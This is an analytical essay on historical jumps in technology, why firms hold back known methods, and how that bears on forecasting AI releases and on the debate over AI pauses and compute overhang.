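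The choice of curve matters even more. Warships had been growing at an increasing rate, and one curve that fits them well rises towards infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere checked the case independently using length, and found that the ship was not quite twice as long as those before it and about 40 years ahead. The Great Eastern was clearly extraordinary, but estimates of its lead range from about a decade to four centuries, depending on the measure and the curve.

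The Great Eastern failed as a business. There was never enough traffic to the Far East, so its owners put it on the Atlantic, where it ran at a loss and never filled its holds. A boiler explosion killed six people on its maiden voyage. When it later struck a rock, no American dry dock was big enough to repair it. Its owners sold it in 1864, and it went on to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger ship.

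Brunel's ship meets most of the tests for a known method that went unused. The means existed, and a rich enough company could have put them together, but other shipbuilders held back because they correctly expected no profit. Korzekwa (2022) says in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that many records for ship size and building height were broken mainly because somebody had the money and the desire to do it. Someone studying engines and iron in 1850 could have worked out that such a ship was possible, but would have needed to know about Brunel's plans to predict when it would appear.

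The Paris Gun is a similar case. Germany used it in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells reached an altitude of about 25 miles, compared with an earlier record of about one mile. It was inaccurate, fired a small shell and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one until Germany decided to frighten the people of Paris.

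These two jumps were in height and size, which are features of a product rather than its purpose. The 16 trends of that kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A builder willing to give up everything else can increase one feature greatly. The same caution applies to AI test scores, because a company can spend heavily to set a record on one test with a system that few customers would pay for.

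### When a barrier hides fast progress

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how a long wait can make a jump bigger. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have beaten the ships' record by only about six years' worth of progress. But the crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles, which aircraft didn't have until 1919. By then they were so fast that the jump was equal to 351 years' worth of progress.

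The formula for a jump after a wait, from the dubbing studio example, also applies here. With an initial lead of 6 years and a wait of 16, a jump of 351 years implies that aircraft were gaining speed more than twenty times as fast as ships. The barrier here was technical, but fear of a lawsuit could hide progress in the same way. Anyone who plotted the speed and range of aircraft, rather than only Atlantic crossings, could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles.

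A technology that breaks a record may still be of little use at first. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks. Korzekwa finds that most new technologies start out this badly and then improve quickly, though he gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns in his essay is mostly wrong.

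### The search for catch-up growth

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, investigated whether progress in a technology speeds up after an outside interruption, because some people argue that a pause in AI development would lead to a rush afterwards. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports that he looked through several hundred graphs from the 21 case studies in the jump investigation and the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, which mostly records costs and production.

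To count as a match, a technology needed a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. That growth had to come from inputs that had kept improving during the pause. Heninger found one partial match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when industry turned to the war. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds rose very fast for two years but fell slightly short of the old trend, and then progress stopped again.

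Two other graphs also show progress slowing and then speeding up, but for different reasons. The capacity of optical fibre stalled and then caught up because one generation of the technology needed three improvements at once. Progress in particle accelerators slowed whenever a design neared its limits, and sped up with the next design. Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. He found no usable figures on production costs, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

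He offers several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Investors and skilled people also leave a field that looks blocked, and the skilled people are slow to return. If the blocked technology was a major source of demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly. Each of these effects limits what the unused method could achieve, so the wait adds little to the eventual jump.

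Nuclear power illustrates the last two. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Nobody expects reactors to become a million times cheaper, as a simple extension of the old trend would imply if progress had accumulated unused ever since.

### How strong is the evidence against catching up?

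Heninger searched several hundred graphs but doesn't say how many contained an outside interruption, so his result doesn't give a rate of full recovery. The search is also less decisive than the number of graphs suggests. If only five contained an interruption and none of those showed a full recovery, the true chance of recovery could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Critics also proposed the US naval buildup after the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample. The treaty limited the battleships of the main naval powers from 1922 to 1936. By one set of figures, the total tonnage of the US Navy then rose from about 2 million in 1940 to 11 million in 1945. The US entered the war with seven large aircraft carriers and added 27 more. Aircraft had improved greatly during the treaty years, so each new carrier was also far more powerful than a ship of 1922.

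Heninger examined the tonnage figures and found something like a catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with supply ships and were wrong by a factor of ten in places. The larger problem is that the United States built those carriers because it was at war, and would have built a great many even if there had never been a treaty. The case shows how fast a rich country can expand production, but not how much of the expansion was growth that the treaty had delayed.

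The study also concerns a different situation from most of the AI cases. Heninger looked at whole technologies that a war or a government had interrupted, not at methods that established firms avoided and a single newcomer could pick up, as Clearview did with face search. His finding is therefore weak evidence about how such cases end.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts has also studied cases in which people had strong reasons to use a technology and mostly didn't. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Heninger:

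- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy has banned it, and American safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

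Social norms were a major restraint in all three cases. If a drug company broke the rules by infecting volunteers, it would risk a fine, and doctors and regulators might also refuse to deal with it again. Such norms can last for decades, partly because opponents keep citing old disasters. They can also depend on very few people. Climate scientists hardly wrote about geoengineering for years, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

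Regulators are also cautious, because the public blames them if they approve something that goes wrong but gives them little credit for approving something that works.

Restraint also tends to reinforce itself. Many products get cheaper by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, a technology that misses ten doublings stays about nine times as expensive as it would have been. Opponents can then point to the high cost, or to the lack of safety data, as a reason for continued restraint.

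The people who could have acted in these cases might not have gained much, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation. Society would have benefited from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer would probably not have sold many more doses. Companies that sell AI can expect to keep much more of the value they create.

There are many other possible cases. Investors in England are said to have avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Governments gave up most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

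Such lists can overstate the role of principle, because cost and technical doubts often mattered as much. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were dangerous and expensive. But the lists probably also miss many cases, as the record of shelved AI products does, and people later tend to assume that an invention nobody built would never have worked.

### AT&T's answering machine

A commercial case is closer to that of the withheld AI systems. In the 1930s AT&T, which had a monopoly on the American telephone system, built a working answering machine and kept it from its customers. Saunders and Levine (2004), in *Better, Faster, Cheaper*, count it among about forty documented cases they found in a search for suppressed inventions. They had hoped to predict which inventions companies would suppress, but gave up because the circumstances varied too much.

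The basic method was old by then. The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had recorded sound magnetically on wire in 1898, and in Paris in 1900 he showed a machine that could answer a telephone. AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, began its own work in 1930. By 1934 its engineer Clarence Hickman had a machine about six feet tall that picked up an unanswered call, beeped and recorded a message. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold* reports that the machine took messages from callers to the laboratory for six months. Limited trials outside the laboratory also went well.

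AT&T's managers then abandoned the product. They feared that people would stop discussing business deals, or anything illegal or immoral, by telephone if they thought a machine might be recording them. One executive had written in 1930 that such devices would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". The company also wanted to control everything that customers attached to its lines, and it worried that moving into new markets would attract antitrust lawyers. In 1936 it offered a substitute that let small businesses forward their calls to human operators.

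AT&T could block answering machines built by its rivals as well as those built by its own engineers. According to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*, the company and its federal regulator forbade other makers' machines for a number of years. No AI company has that kind of power over its competitors.

Other people developed magnetic recording anyway. In Germany, the chemical company I.G. Farben made plastic tape coated with iron powder in 1934, and the electrical company AEG built a recorder for it, the Magnetophon, the following year. Computer History Museum's *1935* dates AEG's first commercially successful model to 1938 and says it sounded better and cost much less than steel-tape machines like Bell's. During the Second World War, the US government paid two American organisations to develop magnetic recorders for its forces.

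Jack Mullin, an American soldier, brought two Magnetophons home in 1945. In August 1947 he used German machines to record the singer Bing Crosby's radio show, which aired on 1 October, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications. Ampex, a small Californian company, introduced its own recorder in 1948. Hammar credits the transformation of American recording to Mullin and three other engineers from the San Francisco area, two of them at Ampex, rather than to big companies such as General Electric, RCA or Westinghouse. American broadcasters saw the change happen in about two years, but German engineers had been improving the same machine for more than a decade.

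How long the public waited depends on the product and the country. Tim Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, counts the time until the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company archives, which is how long the secret lasted. German customers could buy a good recorder within about four years of Hickman's trial, and Americans within about fourteen. AT&T's own customers waited 17 years for an answering machine.

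AT&T's reluctance probably explains most of that last figure, because the machine worked and the company controlled the lines. It explains much less of the wait for studio recorders, which needed better tape than Bell had. The war also delayed civilian products. Clark (1993) nevertheless concludes that social and economic factors slowed magnetic recording in the United States.

Fluorescent lighting followed a similar course. Saunders and Levine report that General Electric and Westinghouse held it back while they went on selling ordinary bulbs, partly because electricity companies feared it would reduce demand for power. They released it in 1938, when a newcomer, Sylvania, began selling its own.

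### How much of this carries over to AI

The long delays in these histories mostly depended on someone being able to stop everyone else. AT&T controlled its network, and governments can easily see a nuclear power station being built. But AI has many competing firms, and a newcomer can often copy a published method or rent a model. Where outsiders did break through, the wait was usually between a few months and four years. Restraint should last longer for the most expensive training runs, because only a handful of companies can afford them, and all of those companies would have to hold back.

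Norms may also be weaker in AI. The taboo on geoengineering took hold early, when the field was small, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. An inspector would also find it hard to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is updating a search engine. But the large technology companies observed a taboo on naming strangers from photographs for about a decade, so norms can restrain the firms with the most to lose, even if they don't restrain newcomers.

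The histories are more useful for judging how large a jump to expect. Heninger's explanations for the lack of catch-up growth apply best when a whole field stops, because its suppliers then lose their main customer and its experts leave. Avoiding one AI product doesn't have these effects. When companies stayed away from generated songs, chips continued to improve for other reasons, and speech researchers developed the audio compression that song generators would later use. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, which improved regardless of the land speed record. A single avoided product therefore resembles the land speed record, Heninger's one partial match, more than it resembles nuclear power. Even in that case, the first jet-powered record came five years after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958, because someone still had to build a jet-powered car.

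## Why established firms hold back and who moves first

AT&T kept answering machines from its customers for 17 years because it could also stop other companies from selling them. Economists have a model that explains why a firm in that position would hold back and why a newcomer usually wouldn't. How long a method goes unused, and how big a jump follows, then depends mostly on how many others can use it and how quickly its potential grows in the meantime.

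### The replacement effect

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what a monopolist and an outsider would gain from the same cost-reducing invention. A monopolist that earns P before the invention and P′ after it gains only P′ − P. An outsider that licenses a large enough improvement to a competitive industry gains all of P′, because it had no earlier profit to lose. Economists now call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces what it already earned.

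Suppose an established firm expects to earn $80 million from an old product over the next few years. A new product would earn $100 million but take all the old one's customers. Launching it would bring the firm only $20 million more, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. If the product costs $50 million to develop, only the newcomer will develop it.

The replacement effect is weaker when the new product is far more valuable than the old one. If the new product would earn $800 million, the established firm would gain $720 million, or 90% of what a newcomer would. Arrow likewise found that the newcomer's relative advantage shrinks as inventions get bigger. The replacement effect therefore doesn't explain well why a firm would knowingly pass up something worth many times its current business.

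It also can't explain why a firm would withhold a product it has already paid to develop, because launching it would still gain the firm $20 million. Reputation and legal risk can explain this. Suppose the launch carries a 2% risk of a scandal or lawsuit that would cost the established firm $1.5 billion across all its businesses. A newcomer worth $50 million can lose no more than $50 million.

| Expected effect of launching, in $ millions | Established firm | Newcomer |
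|---|---|---|
| Profit from the new product | +100 | +100 |
| Lost profit from the old product | −80 | 0 |
| 2% risk of a scandal or lawsuit | −30 | −1 |
| Total | −10 | +99 |

A newcomer's investors can accept the risk of a ruinous lawsuit, as Suno's backers did, because they can't lose more than they invested. Arrow thought large corporations were better placed to take research risks, since a firm with many small projects can absorb a few failures. That works when a project fails quietly, but a scandal is harder to absorb because it can damage all the firm's other products at once.

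Cautious firms also have trouble keeping what they know to themselves. Arrow pointed out that using information reveals some of it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs. Former Google researchers founded both Character Technologies and Udio. If a firm keeps refusing to release its researchers' work, they may leave and use what they learned there to compete with it.

### When a rival might launch first

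The strongest objection to this account is that an established firm also has the most to lose if a rival launches first. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and he treated a temporary monopoly that newcomers could enter as closer to competition. AT&T fits his assumption well, but Google in 2022 does not, because its dominance in search gave it no power to stop OpenAI.

In the example above, launching leaves the established firm with an expected $70 million, after subtracting $30 million for the risk of scandal. If it waits and no rival launches, it keeps its $80 million. If a rival does launch, suppose it keeps only $10 million. With a probability q that a rival launches, waiting is worth

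80 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 80 − 70q.

This falls below 70 once q exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. The example assumes that whoever launches first takes the whole market, so the real threshold would usually be higher. But it shows how a firm can switch from refusing to releasing just by deciding that a rival is likely to act, as Google decided after ChatGPT. The firm doesn't need a better product or a different view of the harm.

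Cozzi (2007) argues in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* that competition can remove the replacement effect altogether, because a patent holder has no reason to avoid research that would make its product obsolete if rivals will do so just as soon anyway. That result requires perfect competition in research. Only a few companies can afford the largest AI models, so restraint by one of them might delay a method's first use.

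In 1982, the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that an established firm may even have more reason to launch a new product than a newcomer does. Suppose a firm would earn $100 million if it sold both the old and new products, but it and a rival would earn $40 million each if they competed. Letting the rival in would cost the firm $60 million, while the rival would gain only $40 million. *Product Innovation Incentives* adds that a monopolist selling both products can set their prices together. It might raise the old product's price to push customers towards the new one, and the gain from coordinating prices can outweigh the profit the new product takes from the old.

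Theory therefore implies that large firms are most likely to hold back when they think nobody else will act soon, when the new product would mainly take sales from the old one, and when a scandal over the new product could harm the rest of the business.

### Christensen's account

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, offered another explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He argued that well-run firms miss some products because they listen to their best customers. A new product may be cheaper or simpler but worse at what those customers care about, so the firm puts its money and staff elsewhere. A newcomer sells it to a small group that doesn't mind its faults, and improves it until the main customers want it too. By then the newcomer has years of experience with the product.

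Disk drives were Christensen's main example. In 1985 Seagate, a leading manufacturer, had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive, smaller than the ones it sold. Its main customers made desktop computers and wanted more storage, so Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, which former Seagate employees helped found, sold similar drives to makers of portable computers. Seagate began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988.

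Arrow's monopolist knows what the invention is worth, whereas Christensen's firm underestimates it. Google partly fits both descriptions. It judged chatbots by the standards of search and was unsure of the demand, but it kept investing in LaMDA, which Christensen's firms wouldn't do for a product they thought unimportant. Christensen's account fits face search even less well, because Facebook understood the appeal and held back for fear of controversy.

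### The least cautious actor decides

One actor can release something even if nearly everyone else who could do so thinks it unwise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can act alone. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best for the group, because the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act.

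Suppose a release would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates that value with an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the system if the estimate is above zero. A single developer would make this mistake 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes it is 58%, and with fifty it is over 99.9%, even though each developer is as careful as before.

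The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also makes this comparison. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a "principle of conformity", under which people would give weight to what others in the group think before acting alone.

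*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record doesn't support this principle, and reports that Bostrom and colleagues concede the point. Requiring unanimity can also block good releases. If the release in the example were good, with a true value of +1, each developer would approve it 84% of the time, but all five would approve it only 42% of the time.

The theory's main lesson for forecasters is that the average firm's caution is weak evidence of when a product will appear. This holds whether acting alone is good or bad. Unlike the altruists in the theory, companies keep the profit from a launch while other people bear much of the harm, which gives them a further reason to go ahead.

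### How the number of actors changes the wait

If n actors each have an independent chance p of launching in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, the results are:

| Actors | Chance of a launch within one year | Within five years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 19.5 years |
| 5 | 23% | 72% | 3.9 years |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% | about 5 months |

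Real firms differ in how cautious they are. If four firms each have a 1% chance of moving and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one moves is still 23%, but without the fifth firm it would be 4%. A forecaster who interviewed the four cautious firms would learn almost nothing about the likely date. Finding out whether a fifth exists would be much more useful, though harder, because it may be an unknown start-up.

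These figures assume that the actors decide independently, which they often don't. Firms face the same laws, hire similar lawyers and read the same news. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the legal climate is friendly, in which case each actor has a 10% chance of launching that year. If the climate is hostile, nobody launches. The average chance per actor is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of fifty launches drops from 92% to 50%. Adding more actors hardly raises that chance, because none of them would launch in a hostile climate.

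A launch can also change rivals' decisions. It shows whether customers want the product and how the public and the courts react, and it may take away the old profits that rivals were protecting. If a launch by one of five firms raises the yearly chance for each of the others from 5% to 50%, the chance that at least one of the other four follows within a year rises from 19% to 94%. The result is a long quiet period followed by several launches close together, so the rate of launches during the quiet years is a poor guide to the rate of later launches.

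A launch that goes badly can instead make rivals more cautious than before, for example if a court orders the first company to pay ruinous damages. Forecasters therefore need to consider both how likely the first launch is and how rivals would probably react to it.

### A simple model of the jump

The wait affects the size of the jump as well as its date. The formula from the dubbing example becomes simpler if the unused method is only as good as public systems on its feasible date. If its potential then pulls ahead of them by g points a year (f − v in the earlier formula), the jump in points after a holding time of H years is

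J = g × H.

In words, the size of the jump is the holding time multiplied by the rate at which unused potential grows.

The number of actors determines the likely wait. If each of n actors launches at a constant rate h, the average wait is 1/(n × h), and the average jump is

average J = g / (n × h).

A 5% yearly chance corresponds to a rate of about 0.051, which gives these average jumps:

| Actors | Gap grows by 1 point a year | Gap grows by 10 points a year |
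|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 points | 195 points |
| 5 | 3.9 points | 39 points |
| 50 | 0.4 points | 3.9 points |

Jumps are large when only a few actors can launch and the hidden potential grows quickly. When many can launch, one of them does so before much potential has built up, so the jump is small. In this model, ten times as many actors exactly offset growth that is ten times as fast. Voice cloning resembles the bottom row, since ElevenLabs opened to the public within about three months of the feasible date. AT&T resembles the top row, but its machine improved so little while shelved that the long wait need not have produced a large jump.

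Waits vary widely around these averages. If the rate is constant, about 5% of waits last more than three times the average, which is almost 12 years for five actors. A few long waits would therefore account for a large share of the progress that arrives in jumps, and a collection of ten or twenty cases could easily include none of them.

However, the number of actors in AI rarely stays constant. Computing gets cheaper, researchers publish their methods and employees move between firms. If one actor can launch at the start and the number doubles every year, the median wait falls from 13.5 years to about 3.4. Better chips and other changes that increase a method's hidden potential often also increase the number of people who can use it. This makes a very large jump less likely than it would be if the number of actors stayed constant.

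A small newcomer's first release is also more likely than a large firm's finished system to fall short of the method's full potential. The largest jumps should therefore come from expensive systems that only a few organisations can build, if all of those organisations hold back at the same time.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on unused opportunities

How often these conditions occur is part of a long dispute between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, works on making AI systems safe, and Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano made his case for gradual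 change in a 2018 essay, and the two argued about it at length in the autumn of 2021.

Christiano argues mainly from competition. If a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will work on it and quickly make the easy improvements. Weaker versions of a valuable system should also be worth building. For example, if it is profitable to raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable to raise half as much to train one that could only transform it. That earlier investor would have collected the profits in the meantime. Christiano presents this as a tendency, not a law, and expects most large jumps to come in areas that few people work on. He estimated that DeepMind's best program for the board game Go was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and attributed this to a large team taking on a problem that had received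 very little investment.

Yudkowsky doubts that investors search so thoroughly. He argues that important inventions often begin as odd projects on the edge of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did while most spending on transport went elsewhere. Billions of dollars for AI don't guarantee that anyone is funding the method that turns out to matter. He also thinks that rules and habits prevent many weaker systems from making money. A car that handles 99% of road situations earns very little, although someone could in principle build a city to suit it. If weaker versions can't make a profit, Christiano's investor has no reason to build them.

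In November 2021 they disagreed about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one outside estimate, a leading DeepMind system would have needed four times as much play. Christiano thought the program mainly combined two published methods, one for searching through possible moves and one for predicting what would happen in the game. He said that combining them would alone have beaten the previous record by a wide margin.

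EfficientZero was therefore at least partly a known method that nobody had used. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had missed a large advance in a line of research it cared about. Christiano replied that few people had been trying to set this record and that it had almost no economic value. Neither explanation involves reluctance to use the method, since no one feared being sued for research on Atari games.

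Neither of them was writing about generated songs or face search, but their arguments imply different expectations for such cases:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Where unused methods turn up | mostly in neglected areas with little money at stake | also on the edges of rich, crowded fields |
| How long a valuable method stays unused | usually not long, because several firms are looking | possibly years |
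| The first product | modest at first, then steadily better | possibly powerful at once, with no profitable predecessor |
| Evidence against this view | a method worth billions stays open to many firms for years, then suddenly earns far more than it cost | in a fair sample, rivals nearly always pick up valuable methods within months, and weaker versions were already on sale |

No single case can settle the matter, because both views allow exceptions. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky made too few predictions that could turn out wrong, and Yudkowsky replied that his view allows trends either to continue or to break. Suppose the chance that a valuable method will stay unused for years is 10% on Christiano's view and 30% on Yudkowsky's. One such case would favour Yudkowsky's view by three to one. A method that was picked up quickly would favour Christiano's by only nine to seven, so offsetting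 one long delay would take between four and five quick adoptions. This comparison requires a fair sample of methods, and the famous cases are not a fair sample.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one clear disagreement, over whether an AI system would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, while Christiano settled on about 8%. OpenAI's experimental model reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one, but it tested their views on how fast AI would progress in mathematics more than those on unused opportunities.

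The cases of reluctance in AI tend to support Christiano's view of how long the wait lasts. Voice cloning took months to reach the public, and personal agents took nine months at most. Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so several firms were working on the same idea, as Christiano would expect. However, developers failed to build a popular chatbot on OpenAI's models in 2022. If OpenAI's rules discouraged them, that supports Yudkowsky's point that rules can keep a profitable product off the market.

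Christiano's argument depends on people being willing to use the AI they have. He thought AI would very probably advance abruptly if people refused to use it to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. In the jump model, this is the case where every capable actor waits while the potential keeps growing.

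## Whether holding back stores up a jump: the dispute over early release and pauses

If every capable company waits while a method's potential keeps growing, the eventual release could bring years of progress in one step. Some people conclude that companies should not wait. They argue as follows:

1. While people hold back from using a technology, the chips, data and research behind it keep improving, so the unused potential grows.
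2. When the restraint ends, all of that potential comes into use at once.
3. A sudden change is harder for society to handle than a gradual one of the same size.
4. Developers should therefore release each advance soon after they can build it.

People have made the same argument against pausing AI development altogether. A pause became a practical question on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was slowing parts of its own work and OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits.

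### How OpenAI and Christiano have used the argument

OpenAI has defended gradual public release in this way for years. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement from February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition to AI as capable as people would give institutions time to understand and regulate it. He also thought that if such AI arrived soon, progress afterwards would probably be slower, because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning fewer spare computers for the new systems to use. Altman decided to launch ChatGPT before GPT-4 partly to avoid the shock of introducing both together.

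The argument suited a company that already wanted to sell products. Critics also saw a contradiction in February 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. If spare computing power is the danger, making more chips could add to it unless laboratories use every new chip immediately.

Paul Christiano's version is narrower and applies to obvious omissions, which somebody will fix eventually. Whoever fixes one later will probably have more money and better models, and so fix it faster. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, and some people thought this work had sped up AI dangerously by making language models more useful. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he replied that avoiding the method would at best have created an overhang. People would have underestimated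 the models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they noticed what the models could do.

### Does the potential keep growing?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, considers a cap on how much computing power labs may use to train a model. He argues that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or labs evade it, and if progress can then largely return to where it would have been without the cap.

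He compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, laboratories catch up with an underlying curve that kept rising during the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

One formula covers both models and everything between them. If restraint lasts for a time H, unused potential grows at a rate r during it, and progress would otherwise have run at a rate s, then

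lasting delay = H × (1 − r/s).

If nothing improves during the pause, r is zero and the delay lasts in full. If everything improves at the usual speed, r equals s, and the pause causes no lasting delay but ends in a large jump.

Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of computing in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, a laboratory with enough chips could catch up as soon as a cap ended. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do, so the 2018 model would probably have been much weaker. A cap on computing therefore stores up a jump mainly if research on algorithms continues.

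Other sources of progress don't accumulate during a pause. A laboratory learns from each large training run how to do the next one. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers, produce useful data and help with research. Stein-Perlman thinks these feedback loops make full catch-up less realistic, although a frightening new ability could turn the public against AI and slow its progress. Jeffrey Heninger searched older technologies for this kind of catch-up and found only one partial match, which supports the same view.

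A cap might instead make the unused potential grow faster, if laboratories that can't train larger models put more effort into efficiency. Stein-Perlman doubts this. He guesses that the staff who scale up training runs can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, and says that money doesn't limit that research. He also asks why a laboratory that could freely have made more algorithmic progress wasn't already doing so. Some improvements also work only at larger scales. DeepSeek, which has had limited access to the best American chips, is the usual counterexample, but Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that its cheap training run was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs.

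Running a model after training also takes chips. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 graphics chips to train but only about 8 to run. On those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies. A cap on training does not limit the number of copies, which would grow as factories produced more chips.

### How restraint ends

A cap could end suddenly if it expires and the government doesn't extend it, if a court finds it illegal, or if a rival country's success frightens politicians into repealing it. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and suggests planning for it, for example by raising the cap gradually. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. He prefers "pacing", or choosing how fast development proceeds, because it doesn't have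 to end in a sudden restart.

A sudden change of policy doesn't necessarily bring a sudden change in ability, unless the company already has a finished system it hasn't released. Google, for example, needed about two years after releasing Bard to catch up with OpenAI.

### What early release costs

The feedback loops that make catch-up harder also weaken the case for early release. If using a method brings in money and talent, releasing it early speeds up later progress. Suppose a method's potential grows by 10 points a year while nobody uses it and 12 points a year once somebody does, and that it becomes dangerous 60 points from now. Developers who release it immediately will reach that level in five years. If they hold it back for two years, its release will bring a jump of 20 points, but they will reach the dangerous level four months later than if they had released it immediately. If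 use doubles the growth rate to 20 points a year, the same two-year delay postpones the dangerous level by a full year.

The rush that followed ChatGPT suggests that this effect can be large, though nobody knows how much of the rush would have happened anyway when GPT-4 came out.

Whether the extra time is worth a jump depends on what people would do with it. Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is to have two years of progress spread over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once. He thinks time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because safety researchers will then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. A pause that adds two years now but shortens that later period could do more harm than good. But a pause close to that period that ended gradually would add time when he thinks it matters most.

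### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he argues that companies need to slow down, and he lists measures that Anthropic has taken. These measures hold back different things, so they should have different effects.

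| Measure | What waits | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | the first stage of training for the next model, from November to January | smaller-scale research |
| Pause in general releases | public access to new frontier models, until filters against misuse improve | training and research inside Anthropic |
| 14-day wait | using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable | the same research with older models |

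The early-release argument applies best to the release pause. Stein-Perlman points out that laboratories learn to build more powerful models by training them, so they can keep improving without releasing anything. The public loses the chance to adapt, though alarming demonstrations can partly make up for this. When Anthropic resumes general releases, customers may therefore see a larger jump in capability than its staff did, as they would after any staged release.

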